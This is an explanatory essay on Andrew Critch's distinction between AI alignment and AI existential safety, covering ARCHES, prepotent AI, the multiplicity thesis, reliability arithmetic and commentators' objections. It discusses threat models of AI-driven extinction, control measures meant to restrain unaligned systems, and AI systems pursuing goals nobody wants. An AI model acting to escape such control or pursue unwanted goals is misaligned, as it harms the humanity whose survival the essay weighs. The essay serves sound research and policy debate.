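# Andrew Critch's Distinction Between AI Alignment and AI Existential Safety

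## What AI alignment meant by 2020, and Critch's earlier report on extinction risk

Andrew Critch distinguishes artificial intelligence (AI) alignment from AI existential safety. Alignment, as Critch uses the word, means getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants. Existential safety means keeping AI from causing human extinction or something equally grave. Critch holds that these are separate goals, and that AI systems could do what their users want while the technology as a whole still destroyed humanity. Critch (2020) made this argument in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published on 19 November 2020 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss AI risk.

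Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 and worked in algorithmic stock trading for a year before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In 2017 he moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He formed most of the views in the November post during two years of work on a longer report with David Krueger, then at the University of Montreal. That report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), appeared in mid-2020.

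The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as a risk that threatens either to end the intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. A civilization could therefore survive an existential catastrophe. Bostrom includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, and "flawed realization", in which it gets there in a way that is irreparably bad. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Critch and Krueger left stagnation and flawed futures out of ARCHES, mainly to avoid a debate over how bad a future has to be to count as existential, since survival is easier to agree on.

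### Narrow and broad senses of alignment

Critch defines alignment as getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what "a human person or institution wants it to do". A system that tries to do what its user wants has intent alignment, and one that succeeds has impact alignment. Suppose a shopping assistant buys apples because it mistakenly believes its owner likes them, when she prefers oranges. The assistant has intent alignment because it was trying to do what she wanted, but on this occasion it lacks impact alignment because she didn't get oranges.

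Critch maintains that technical writers had settled on this narrow sense, and cites uses from 2002, 2014 and 2018. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-Agent Value Alignment*, started from the principal-agent problem, in which a principal has to hand a job to an agent whose aims differ. Their principal was a user and their agent was a machine with a limited range of perceptions and actions, so the two framed the task differently. They identified conditions necessary for trust between such a pair and proved, by construction, that one can always create them. As far as Critch knows, this paper introduced the concept of alignment into AI research, for reasons unrelated to extinction. The proceedings that contain it, AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, support his view, since they also include papers on an adaptive driving aid and on safe learning in primates.

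The 2014 case takes more interpretation. Critch grants that Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI wrote *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* with all of humanity in mind, but he argues that the technical problems in it all concern impact alignment, with the possible exception of "Vingean reflection" (how a system should reason about agents more capable than itself). Only months before he made this argument, he and Krueger had cited the same paper for a wider definition of alignment, in which an AI system behaves well by the values of "a human, an institution, or humanity as a whole".

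Paul Christiano's usage in 2018 fits Critch's account best. Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He set aside the question of what is right, and acknowledged that other definitions were much broader. Some readers objected that MIRI had used the word more broadly before him, which he disputed. The narrow sense was therefore common by 2020, but not universal.

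In the broad sense, alignment means that people develop and use AI in ways that accord with human values at large. Critch considers this an important goal and would like it to have its own name, perhaps "civilizational alignment". He doubts that "AI alignment" can work as that name, because AI researchers already interpret the phrase narrowly and because AI governance, at least in democracies, already deals with the broader problem.

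His advice has not ended the ambiguity. In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Hu (2026) starts with three interpretations of alignment, in which machines do what their users intend, what they prefer, or what would benefit them. Hu then adds a fourth, doing what is morally right, because the first three leave out everyone except the user. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a matter of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost".

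### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES for AI researchers, and examined how twenty-nine directions of technical research might affect human survival. They wanted a way to think about extinction that would hold up however AI developed, and said explicitly that they were not trying to show that extinction was likely.

For that reason they did not start from superintelligence, Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A machine might threaten humanity without being good at everything, and Bostrom's arguments seemed to them to assume that it would behave roughly like a rational agent. They proposed the concept of prepotent AI instead. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would satisfy two conditions:

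- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed to try. Changing the form it takes does not count as stopping it.

Several different abilities might be enough. A system could outdo the world's best scientists and engineers combined. It could copy itself and use up physical resources too quickly for anyone to intervene, or manipulate nations into giving up control of theirs. Critch and Krueger compare the self-copying case to a virus, which can destroy a large organism without being more intelligent than its host in any natural sense, because it only has to get past the immune system.

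A prepotent system is not deadly by definition, but Critch and Krueger thought it probably would be if nobody worked to make it safe. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and air pressure and temperature within narrow limits, while machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most states the Earth could end up in would therefore kill everyone. They called this the human fragility argument, and compared an arbitrarily generated prepotent system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would most likely be uninhabitable.

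The comparison is limited because developers do not pick their systems at random, as Critch and Krueger recognize. They write that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they decline to estimate how much would be enough. CHAI, Critch's employer, made a stronger claim in its announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), calling the threat from prepotence "arguably inevitable".

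### Delegation and the multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which humans hand a task they want done to one or more systems. They classify cases by the number of human stakeholders, listed first, and the number of AI systems.

| Arrangement | Who delegates to what | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person or institution to one AI system | A traveller has an assistant program book a hotel |
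| Single/multi | One person or institution to several AI systems | A company runs a fleet of robots in its warehouse |
| Multi/single | Several people or institutions to one AI system | Flatmates share a thermostat that learns when to heat the flat |
| Multi/multi | Several people or institutions to several AI systems | Commuters follow different navigation apps over the same roads |

An institution counts as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. According to Critch and Krueger, researchers have yet to settle when that assumption is fair.

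ARCHES, Critch's 2020 report with David Krueger, says successful delegation depends on three human abilities: comprehension, instruction and control. It gives the example of a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works and what he can do. She has to explain her wishes so that he understands them. She also needs a way to cancel his access to the building if he starts to behave erratically, because even an employee who sincerely wants to help can go badly wrong.

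They preferred "delegation" to "alignment" because it extends more easily to groups. With one person and one machine, the meaning of "aligned" is fairly clear. With many machines, it could mean that each is aligned with its own user, or that the whole collection is aligned. One can hold without the other. For example, every navigation app may find its driver the quickest route, while together the apps fill a residential street with traffic that none of the drivers wanted.

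Most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger found this understandable, because getting a machine to do what even one person wants was still hard. But they doubted that a powerful system would stay in that arrangement for long. If a small team built one and could control it, outsiders would want to own it or share control of it, because so much would depend on how the team used it. The team might disagree about what to do next, especially if its members had never expected to succeed and so had never settled the question. It could also make money by selling copies. Other research groups, having seen what the system could do, would have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own.

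The multiplicity thesis is that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for more stakeholders to share control, for more such systems to appear, or both. More stakeholders become involved because of outside pressure and internal quarrels, and more systems appear through sales and imitation. A government could ban sales, or a team could keep its methods secret, but they would have to resist these pressures deliberately.

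### Whether single/single solutions would be enough

If the multiplicity thesis is right, a good solution for one user and one machine will soon be used in settings with many users and many machines. Critch and Krueger ask whether society could handle that without further technical preparation, and argue both sides.

On the optimistic view, people and institutions would use non-technical means to coordinate, either agreeing never to build prepotent AI or making sure that it preserved human life. Critch and Krueger point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-damaging chemicals, which they date to 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy that created and governed internet protocols such as TCP/IP by "rough consensus and running code".

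On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate without tools prepared beforehand. Critch and Krueger's main precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. They attribute it to the algorithmic trading systems of competing firms. If AI lets algorithms interact in many more areas of life than the stock market, they argue, unexpected interactions could do far more damage and be hard to foresee in detail. They also cite the First World War, in which commanders' tactics lagged behind machine guns and mustard gas.

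The two sets of examples differ more in speed than in goodwill. Diplomats had years to respond to the ozone problem, while traders in the 2010 crash had minutes. Still, the market recovered the same afternoon. The crash is good evidence that competing algorithms can produce an unplanned outcome, but much weaker evidence that such an outcome would be irreversible.

Critch and Krueger extend the point about speed with a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than they can today. One day would give each of them nearly three years' worth of thought. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly. But if the industries that gained most were heavy polluters, they could quickly wreck the environment, and the upheaval could tempt many groups to seize power by destructive means. Critch and Krueger suggest that the spread of powerful single/single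 AI could unsettle society in a similar way. The thought experiment does not show that it would, since it leaves open whether faster thinking would help peacemakers as much as everyone else.

They also explain how useful research could contribute to such a result. If single/single delegation improves greatly while multi/multi delegation stays poorly understood, companies could release systems that each serve a different customer, with none of the designers having accounted for how the systems will interact. Knowledge about single/single delegation helps with multi/multi delegation, but products can spread faster than that knowledge does.

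Critch and Krueger do not choose between optimism and pessimism. They make what they call a value judgement that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the lack of solutions makes the world unstable. Critch himself leaned towards the pessimists. According to the summary of his September 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, he thought existential risk was most likely to come from externalities, meaning harms to people outside a transaction, produced by many competing AI systems and stakeholders.

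### "Misaligned" as a word for unsurvivable

The vocabulary of ARCHES made this worry awkward to express. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI system misaligned if its deployment would create conditions that humanity could not survive. They chose survival as the threshold because people disagree about what alignment with all of humanity would mean, but almost everyone agrees that an uninhabitable world would be bad. A prepotent system that overrode most people's wishes but left the Earth habitable would not count as misaligned.

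They also define an "AI system" very broadly, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. In one of their scenarios, Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and Group B independently releases an open-source algorithm that supplies it. Group A's system finds the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Neither group alone is responsible for the outcome, but the system still counts as "misaligned" if humanity could not survive it. A thousand rival products that each obey their owners would also count as a misaligned system if together they made the Earth uninhabitable.

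The following month, a listener to the September interview wrote *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), which praised Critch for separating delegation from alignment and existential safety from safety in general, and urged others who work on these risks to adopt more precise terms. In November Critch went further and removed survival from the meaning of alignment. This change allowed him to say that humanity might die out even if every AI system were aligned with its user, a claim that would have contradicted his earlier definitions.

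## The November 2020 argument that alignment is not enough

Critch's definition of alignment no longer included survival, so he needed another name for the goal of keeping humanity alive. He chose "AI existential safety" and defined it as preventing AI technology from creating dangers "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". ARCHES had dealt only with extinction. The new definition would also cover a future in which people survived under an inescapable tyranny, if that were as bad as extinction.

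The wider definition again makes it unclear how bad a future has to be to count. In a reply to Paul Christiano under the post, Critch said he would have liked "existential risk" to mean a risk to the existence of humanity, and "existential-level risk" to mean anything equally serious. Little in his argument depends on the difference, because extinction is his main concern throughout.

### Safety, ethics and governance

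Critch separates existential safety from three better-known subjects. AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, from a self-driving car hitting a cyclist to a machine ending civilization. AI ethics concerns the principles that developers and their systems should follow. AI governance concerns which norms to adopt and how to enforce them. He finds that debates about ethics often dwell on edge cases where people disagree, whereas work on governance focuses more on enforcing norms that most people can accept. A rule against causing human extinction ought to be one of the easier norms to agree on.

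Existential safety is part of AI safety, but Critch did not want people to use "AI safety" as a code word for it. He expected this usage to stop working as more researchers took up ordinary safety problems, and he thought extinction deserved a separate discussion from the one about cars. Researchers had previously spoken of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. *Alignment and safety, part one* points out that those labels rested on the assumption that the risk of extinction was far off.

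### Four reasons for separate terms

Critch gives four reasons for not using "alignment" and "existential safety" as synonyms:

1. The usage would not last as the word "alignment" became more popular. It would also offend people on both sides, since those who worry about extinction and those who work on alignment each think that theirs is obviously the subject to discuss.
2. Alignment is a group of well-defined technical problems that are worth solving for many reasons. Its name should not secretly mean preventing extinction.
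3. Existential safety, he claims, is also a problem that researchers can define technically. Its name should not secretly mean getting a system to do what its user asks.
4. Alignment research does not automatically make extinction less likely, and society has to steer its results towards that end. People who treat the two terms as synonyms will be slower to notice when a solution to alignment creates a new danger.

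A reader can favor separate terms for AI alignment and AI existential safety without believing that alignment creates new dangers. Christiano disputed much of the rest of the post, but wrote that he strongly agreed with the benefits of separate terms and generally liked Critch's definitions.

### Later use of the term

Critch predicted that "AI existential safety" would have "reasonable staying power", and the phrase has lasted. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a chapter on the history of the field, cites his post and adopts his definition of the term almost word for word. But it takes its definition of alignment from ARCHES, which allows a system to be aligned with humanity as a whole. Critch had given up that broad sense of alignment by the time he wrote the post.

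The phrase has also spread beyond research. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices, and the term "existential safety index" appeared in the headline of a Fortune article about the results by Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*. For the latest edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts that included Critch's co-author Krueger graded nine companies in six areas. "Existential Safety" was the weakest area, with a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, a D for Google DeepMind, and an F for the other six companies.

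The Index's reviewers judge how well companies have prepared for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. They look at each company's published strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. A strategy can include governance, but most of the evidence concerns whether a company understands and controls its own models. None of the four descriptions mentions harm that might arise when many companies' systems interact, the danger Critch wanted people to stop overlooking, so the Index preserves his term better than the distinction he drew with it.

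The older terms "AI safety" and "alignment" remain unsettled. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports no consensus on which research topics count as AI safety. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* traces "alignment" to the hard technical problem of AI existential safety, while Critch traces it to Shapiro and Shachter's 2002 paper, which was not about extinction. Both accounts may be right. As far as Critch knows, later writers on extinction risk never cited the 2002 paper, so they may have arrived at the word independently. In that case, the paper's earlier date is little evidence of what they meant by it.

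### The "alignment revolution"

About half of Critch's motivation for writing the post was his concern that progress in alignment, which is usually single/single, would not secure existential safety. He argues this most fully in his discussion of computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn information about individuals into group decisions. His argument is a forecast that starts when companies can build AI that is powerful enough to transform society and reliably serves whoever uses it.

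He expects the developers to sell this ability instead of hoarding it. Sales would bring them money and information, while hoarding would look antisocial and displease political elites. Selling also lets the public learn that a capability exists and adapt to it, which gives critics of hoarding a concrete moral argument. Powerful AI that serves its users would therefore spread widely, as in the multiplicity thesis. Critch calls this the "alignment revolution". He admits he could be wrong and welcomes research on what to do if only a few groups hold the technology.

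Events in 2026 partly support Critch's argument. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies developed systems that they judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June, as one would expect from the commercial argument. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. Critch's list of pressures includes nothing like this order, which restricted distribution.

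Critch expects the world to become far harder to understand after this spread, unless humanity works very hard to keep the structure of society simple. People would struggle to follow important international developments and would lose some of their power to hold the world economy accountable for keeping them happy and alive. Events would move too fast for humans to monitor, so algorithms would have to monitor the combined activity of all the other algorithms. He calls this an "algorithmic government" for an "algorithmic society". It would need what he calls an algorithmic social contract, a set of widely acceptable principles that algorithms must obey in relation to people.

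Critch notes that humans could instead agree to stop or slow their use of the new systems until they had adjusted, but he doubts that present legal norms could keep a world economy stable once it had such AI. He still thinks those norms are much better than the replacements that many computer scientists naively propose.

Two observations elsewhere in the post help explain his doubt. The first is that harms are easier to define and punish legally when one party is responsible, so harms that emerge from the interaction of several parties get too little legal attention. The second is that private research was largely unregulated. A technology company could develop almost any algorithm in its own laboratory, while a pharmaceutical company needed authorization to develop a synthetic virus and had to submit to outside audits. Legislators have since begun to address the lack of regulation. The Future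 of Life Institute lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws in force or due to take effect. However, these laws place obligations on individual companies, so they do less about harms that no single company causes.

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano questioned the middle part of the forecast. He argued that AI that can serve a person can also serve a firm or a government, and that systems representing individuals can take part in markets and democracies, so existing institutions would grow more capable along with everyone else. If people could no longer follow what was happening in society, AI that represented their interests better would help, and building it seemed to him an alignment problem.

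Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power would not automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. For that, outsiders would need to see what a system was doing and whether it was fair. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over the systems, which would add to the risk. Neither of them had evidence on how quickly institutions would adapt compared with the economy they govern, and the forecast depends heavily on that.

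Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, described the argument in terms of how fast alignment progresses relative to AI's capabilities. If the ability to align individual systems falls behind those capabilities, the future contains almost nothing that anyone values. If that ability keeps up, but the ability to align all the systems together with society does not, a minority may gain absolute power and abuse it, or factions may go to war. A good future for everyone requires both abilities to keep up. Kosoy was not convinced that the social problem should be the main focus, and wanted more detailed arguments about how hard each problem is and how much one depends on the other.

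A shorter argument that alignment is not enough does not depend on society becoming incomprehensible. In a talk that Jacobine (2025) shared in *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. On this view, an obedient system could be disastrous in the wrong hands. Critch's argument is more ambitious because it is meant to hold even if nobody wants a disaster.

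### Leaving the rest for later

Critch calls it "a terrible idea" to solve alignment first and then ask the aligned systems to solve the remaining problems, because people who had not studied how a society should make collective decisions would be poorly placed to judge whether the systems' answers were reasonable. His objection is strongest for questions of principle, where no experiment would expose a bad answer. It is weaker where checking a solution is easier than finding one, as with many mathematical proofs.

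Like many others, Critch thinks of single/single alignment as a first step towards the multi/multi case, but he is worried by a precedent. Most AI researchers had seen their capabilities work as a stepping stone to safe and useful applications, yet during the 2010s a growing number of them came to feel that the field had not looked far enough ahead. He thinks people who care about existential safety now have to think beyond alignment, just as those researchers had to think beyond capabilities.

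Critch had felt this worry before. In 2011, after months of reflection on a presentation by Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, he came to believe that deep learning would take off and that, contrary to Ng's opinion, it would require a great deal of alignment work. AI researchers told people like him that it was "too soon to think about" alignment. By 2020, he wrote, many alignment researchers felt it was too soon to think about the social problems that came next. His good prediction in 2011 is only weak evidence for his later one, but the precedent does show that companies can use the early stages of a research programme before anyone has worked out the later ones.

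### A million operations

Critch also offers a calculation that helps explain why a method that is good enough for one user may not be good enough for a civilization. He lists operations that could become routine, such as a person delegating a task to an AI system, a company deploying a system in a new context, or one system upgrading another. If such an operation happens a million times, and a failure could cause human extinction, the calculation shows how safe each one must be for us to be just 55% sure that none of them causes extinction.

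If the operations are independent and each is safe with probability *p*, the probability that all of them are safe is *p* multiplied by itself a million times. Setting this equal to 0.55 gives:

*p*^1,000,000 = 0.55, so *p* = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

Each operation therefore has to be about 99.99994% safe, which allows roughly one failure in 1.7 million. If each operation is 99.9999% safe, the chance that all million go well drops from 55% to about 37%, and at 99.999% it is about 1 in 22,000. A 99% chance of survival would require a failure rate of at most about one in 100 million.

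The same reasoning applies to damage that builds up gradually, such as pollution. To keep the total below 100 units over a million operations, each can contribute at most 0.0001 units on average. (The post has 0.00001, which is a slip.)

The probability calculation changes if failures are correlated, and they often would be, because companies run many copies of the same model. In the extreme case, either all million operations are safe or they all fail together. The chance that all are safe then equals the chance that one is, so 55% confidence in a single operation would be enough.

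A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a shared design is sound and never fails, and a 40% chance that it has a flaw that causes disaster once in every thousand uses. A single use is then 99.96% safe, which is far short of Critch's figure, yet the chance of a million uses without disaster is still about 60%. Correlation lowers the reliability that each use needs, but avoiding disaster then depends almost entirely on whether the design is sound.

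Testing would settle that question slowly. A flawed design would pass a thousand trial uses about 37% of the time, so a clean record would reduce the probability of a flaw only from 40% to about 20%. Critch adds that an operation may have been safe a thousand times under controlled conditions while the conditions outside keep changing.

The calculation sets a standard of reliability and does not estimate how dangerous AI is. It counts only failures that would kill everyone before anybody could intervene. Failures in most delegated tasks would be far less serious, so the calculation is most relevant to the rarer operations that could fail this badly, such as a powerful system modifying itself.

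### Four claims, and whether alignment is necessary

Readers sometimes misstate Critch's position as the view that alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential safety. This summary includes a claim he did not make and omits one of his actual claims.

| Claim | What it says | Does Critch argue for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The goals differ | Getting a system to do what its user wants is not the same as preventing an existential catastrophe | Yes |
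| Alignment is insufficient | Aligning every system with its user would not by itself prevent an existential catastrophe | Yes |
| Alignment is unnecessary | Humanity could avoid an existential catastrophe from AI without solving alignment | No |
| More alignment research helps little | Further research mainly speeds up deployment | Yes |

Someone could believe that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for existential safety, and also that extra work on it has little value. Similarly, a car needs brakes, but brakes alone do not make it safe. If the manufacturer is going to fit good brakes anyway, a volunteer who designs slightly better ones may prevent few accidents.

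Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter on alignment research, reported that alignment was "not the same thing" as existential safety and was "insufficient" to guarantee it. Critch still leans slightly towards thinking alignment necessary. He writes that if people want machines to respect their preferences, including the preference to go on existing, they may need powerful machines that understand those preferences.

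The claim that alignment is unnecessary would need a different argument, and the simplest is that humanity could decline to build the dangerous systems. *Is AI Alignment Enough?* makes this kind of argument. If people agreed sufficiently among themselves, they would prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI until its makers could prove it aligned, which they might never be able to do. Agreement among humans would then be enough for safety. The argument is logically sound, since AI that is never built cannot kill anyone. But the agreement would have to last, and anyone who later wanted to build superintelligent AI would still need to solve alignment.

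Developers might also build powerful unaligned systems and restrain them. A commenter on *Don't call it AI alignment* distinguishes alignment from AI control, meaning technical methods that keep humans in charge of a system or limit what it can do. If such restraints were completely reliable, alignment would not be strictly necessary, but they would have to hold against systems that might be more capable than their designers.

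Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment under Critch's post that alignment is necessary. He presumed that people will want powerful AI, either for useful work or to help regulate other AI systems. He then cited a family of arguments that he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. According to these arguments, it is hard to give a powerful system the right objective and hard to ensure that training produces a system that actually pursues it, and failure at either could end humanity's existence. Filan concluded that anyone who accepts this should regard alignment solutions as "necessary, but not sufficient".

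Filan's conclusion applies only if humanity builds powerful AI, so it is consistent with the argument for abstaining. It is also consistent with Critch's claim that alignment is not enough. But it challenges his low opinion of further alignment research, because if alignment is necessary and difficult, developers may deploy powerful systems before solving it.

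## Whether alignment research lowers the risk of extinction

Critch argues that companies already have good reason to pay for alignment research, because AI that ignores what its users want is hard to sell. In his view, further progress mostly lets them release powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about how to use the technology. He concludes that contributions to alignment are "generally unhelpful" to existential safety. This claim is about the marginal value of further research, not the value of the whole field.

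### The scores

Critch rated ten areas of AI research for their helpfulness to existential safety. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had made them with almost no deference to other researchers. The scores account for the likelihood that others will use the results for their own purposes, including harmful ones.

| Research area | Score out of 10 | Critch's main reason |
|---|---|---|
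| Preference learning | 1 | Companies will use it to make products and advertisements that people click on |
| Robustness (working reliably in conditions unlike those in training) | 1 | Companies need it before they can release products, so they will fund it |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several systems together by trial and error) | 2 | Companies will probably use it to run fleets of fast-interacting machines |
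| Computational social choice | 7 | Society will need principles that algorithms must obey, and ways to agree on them |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable to people) | 8 | Developers will misjudge their systems less, and rival nations may find it easier to cooperate |
| Accountability | 8 | Researchers who study accountable systems may start to ask for accountable companies |

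The other four areas scored in between. Research on the foundations of agency scored 3, reducing side effects scored 4, and fairness and human-robot interaction scored 6 each.

When Critch gives a research area a low score, he is not advising people to avoid it. He gave preference learning 4 out of 10 for what it teaches a researcher who cares about extinction, and he told Christiano that he did not want people to be afraid of robustness research because it might hasten powerful AI. His scores cannot show whether he thinks alignment research does a little good or a little harm, but his point about treaties suggests harm.

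The score for interpretability is also hard to reconcile with the others. Critch expected many companies to find that they needed interpretability to develop their products further. By the reasoning he applied to robustness, progress in interpretability would then lead to earlier releases too. He admitted that he might become less keen on the area if all the work seemed aimed at commercial or military ends.

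### Governance demands

Critch preferred that researchers work on governance demands, his term for social and political pressure on AI technology to produce or avoid some effect on society as a whole. People might demand, for example, that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. He wanted computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the following 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions before governments asked for them.

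His reason is that a law or professional standard usually has to look achievable before anyone will adopt it. If meeting a demand would take ten more years of research, a company can say that nobody knows how to do it, and may sincerely believe so. That excuse is weaker if the method is one year away, and weaker still if it already exists. A company that does meet the demand helps legitimize it by showing that its rivals could do the same. Critch's example is Twitter's policy on civic integrity, which he saw as a response to pressure from the public and from Twitter's own employees.

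Daniel Filan objected that the post treated such demands as reliably legitimate. Established companies can capture a regulator and obtain rules that are lenient towards them and strict towards newcomers. People who know little about an activity can also regulate it badly. Critch had praised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for giving humanity (at least in Europe) a bargaining position over how companies use data. Filan replied that the EU is not the same as the people of Europe, so the details of the rules matter a lot. He agreed that giving far more people a say over AI companies would probably improve existential safety, since nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased about the dangers.

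Critch answered that he valued the GDPR for starting a process that later rules could improve. He valued fairness research because people fight less when things are fair. He disagreed with Filan's analysis but agreed with his recommendation that researchers should support the demands that are actually legitimate. Researchers still have to work out which demands are legitimate, and a published technique can make a bad rule feasible as easily as a good one.

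Koen Holtman liked Critch's principle but doubted that a lack of technology was holding back oversight of AI companies. Holtman had worked for a maker of medical equipment. Such companies must document every step of development and testing, even for devices that contain AI, and a regulator can audit the documents and keep a product off the market. Governments could impose the same rules on other AI companies without any technical advance. Holtman therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did. He ranked corrigibility (research on keeping AI systems open to human correction) higher, because he saw no low-tech substitute for it.

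Critch's comparison with pharmaceutical companies, which already submit to outside audits, supports Holtman here. Governments could have demanded paperwork and inspections in 2020. But inspectors also need tests that work. Medical device regulators have a fair idea of what failure looks like, whereas an AI company may be unable to tell an inspector how its model would behave in conditions the company hasn't tested.

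### When companies release a system

Christiano questioned the mechanism behind the marginal-value claim. Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Research on reliability would then change only the release date. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and how fast the system works.

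An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a company scores its system from 0 to 100 on reliability and on speed. Both scores start at 40 and, without extra research, rise by 10 points a year. Extra research doubles the yearly gain in reliability to 20 points and leaves the yearly gain in speed at 10.

| The company releases when | Without the extra research | With the extra research |
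|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 70 | After 3 years, with reliability at 70 | After 1.5 years, with reliability at 70 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 140 | After 3 years, with reliability at 70 and speed at 70 | After 2 years, with reliability at 80 and speed at 60 |

Society loses eighteen months and gets nothing under the first rule, while under the second it loses one year and gets a slower, more reliable system. So society loses time even in Christiano's model, and the disagreement is over whether the added reliability is worth that loss.

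Critch confirmed that he more or less assumed the first rule. He thought reliability matters so much in decisions to release real-world technology that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. He expected slower progress on robustness to delay transformative AI much more than it would worsen the eventual product. Neither he nor Christiano offered data on how companies make these decisions.

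Both rules assume that the company can measure the kind of reliability that matters for survival. Another commenter, Nisan, said he would believe the marginal-value claim if any product that passed internal review and avoided immediate lawsuits were also aligned enough not to end the world. He doubted that alignment was that easy. If he is right, Critch's argument might not apply at all to research on failures that product reviews miss. Companies are not waiting for that research, so it would not lead them to release systems sooner, but it could still make those systems safer.

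### What alignment research might add

Critch saw two main ways alignment could contribute to existential safety. It could serve as a metaphor for making the global effects of AI compatible with human existence, or people could use aligned systems to govern powerful AI and make the world safer. He objected that the metaphor leaves out the interactions among many systems, and that the plan to govern powerful AI amounts to taking over the world.

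Christiano pointed out that this list leaves out the standard argument for working on alignment. AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if those systems are much more competent than humans. This is less likely if developers can better control what their systems try to do. Christiano also opposed taking over the world for the sake of safety, but noted that aligned AI might instead help people negotiate and draft agreements.

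Critch's direct reply dealt with reliability and release dates. Elsewhere in the comments, he attributed the largest share of existential risk to problems other than misalignment between individual systems and their users or creators. That is a reason to prioritize other research, but it does not refute Christiano's argument, since a smaller risk can still be worth reducing.

Rohin Shah argued that Critch's alternative still depends on alignment techniques, because most governance demands will be for vaguely worded properties, such as fairness. To comply, companies have to work out which behaviors count as fair, design a training signal that rewards those behaviors, and make sure the system keeps to them in unfamiliar situations. The second step is close to preference learning and the third is robustness, the two areas that Critch scored lowest. Shah expected this approach to work within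 a decade for some demands, such as ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

Critch could reply that companies will develop these techniques without help. William_S, who made a similar point about fairness and social choice, said he could accept that. Shah also partly agreed about incentives. He had estimated a 10% risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment if people motivated by the long-term future did not intervene. His estimate was that low mainly because companies had strong reasons to avoid such failures. But he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope with AI.

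Yet a 10% risk is large by Critch's own standards. In the same discussion, he said that a tolerable level of existential risk would be below 3% or even 1%. If Shah's estimate is right, the risk from misalignment alone is several times higher than that, even with commercial incentives to reduce it. To defend the marginal-value claim, Critch would need a lower estimate or a reason to think that extra research would barely reduce the risk.

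### Preference learning from 2017 to ChatGPT

In 2017 Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a paper Critch recommended for its educational value. People picked the better of two short clips of a system's behavior. The researchers trained a model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the system's reward. OpenAI later applied the approach, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models.

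In a postscript to his 2025 talk, *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen discusses how RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite. Nielsen thinks RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that ChatGPT's success helped set off a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. Critch had predicted much of this. He expected preference learning to take off in the 2020s, and companies did use it to make a product that people wanted.

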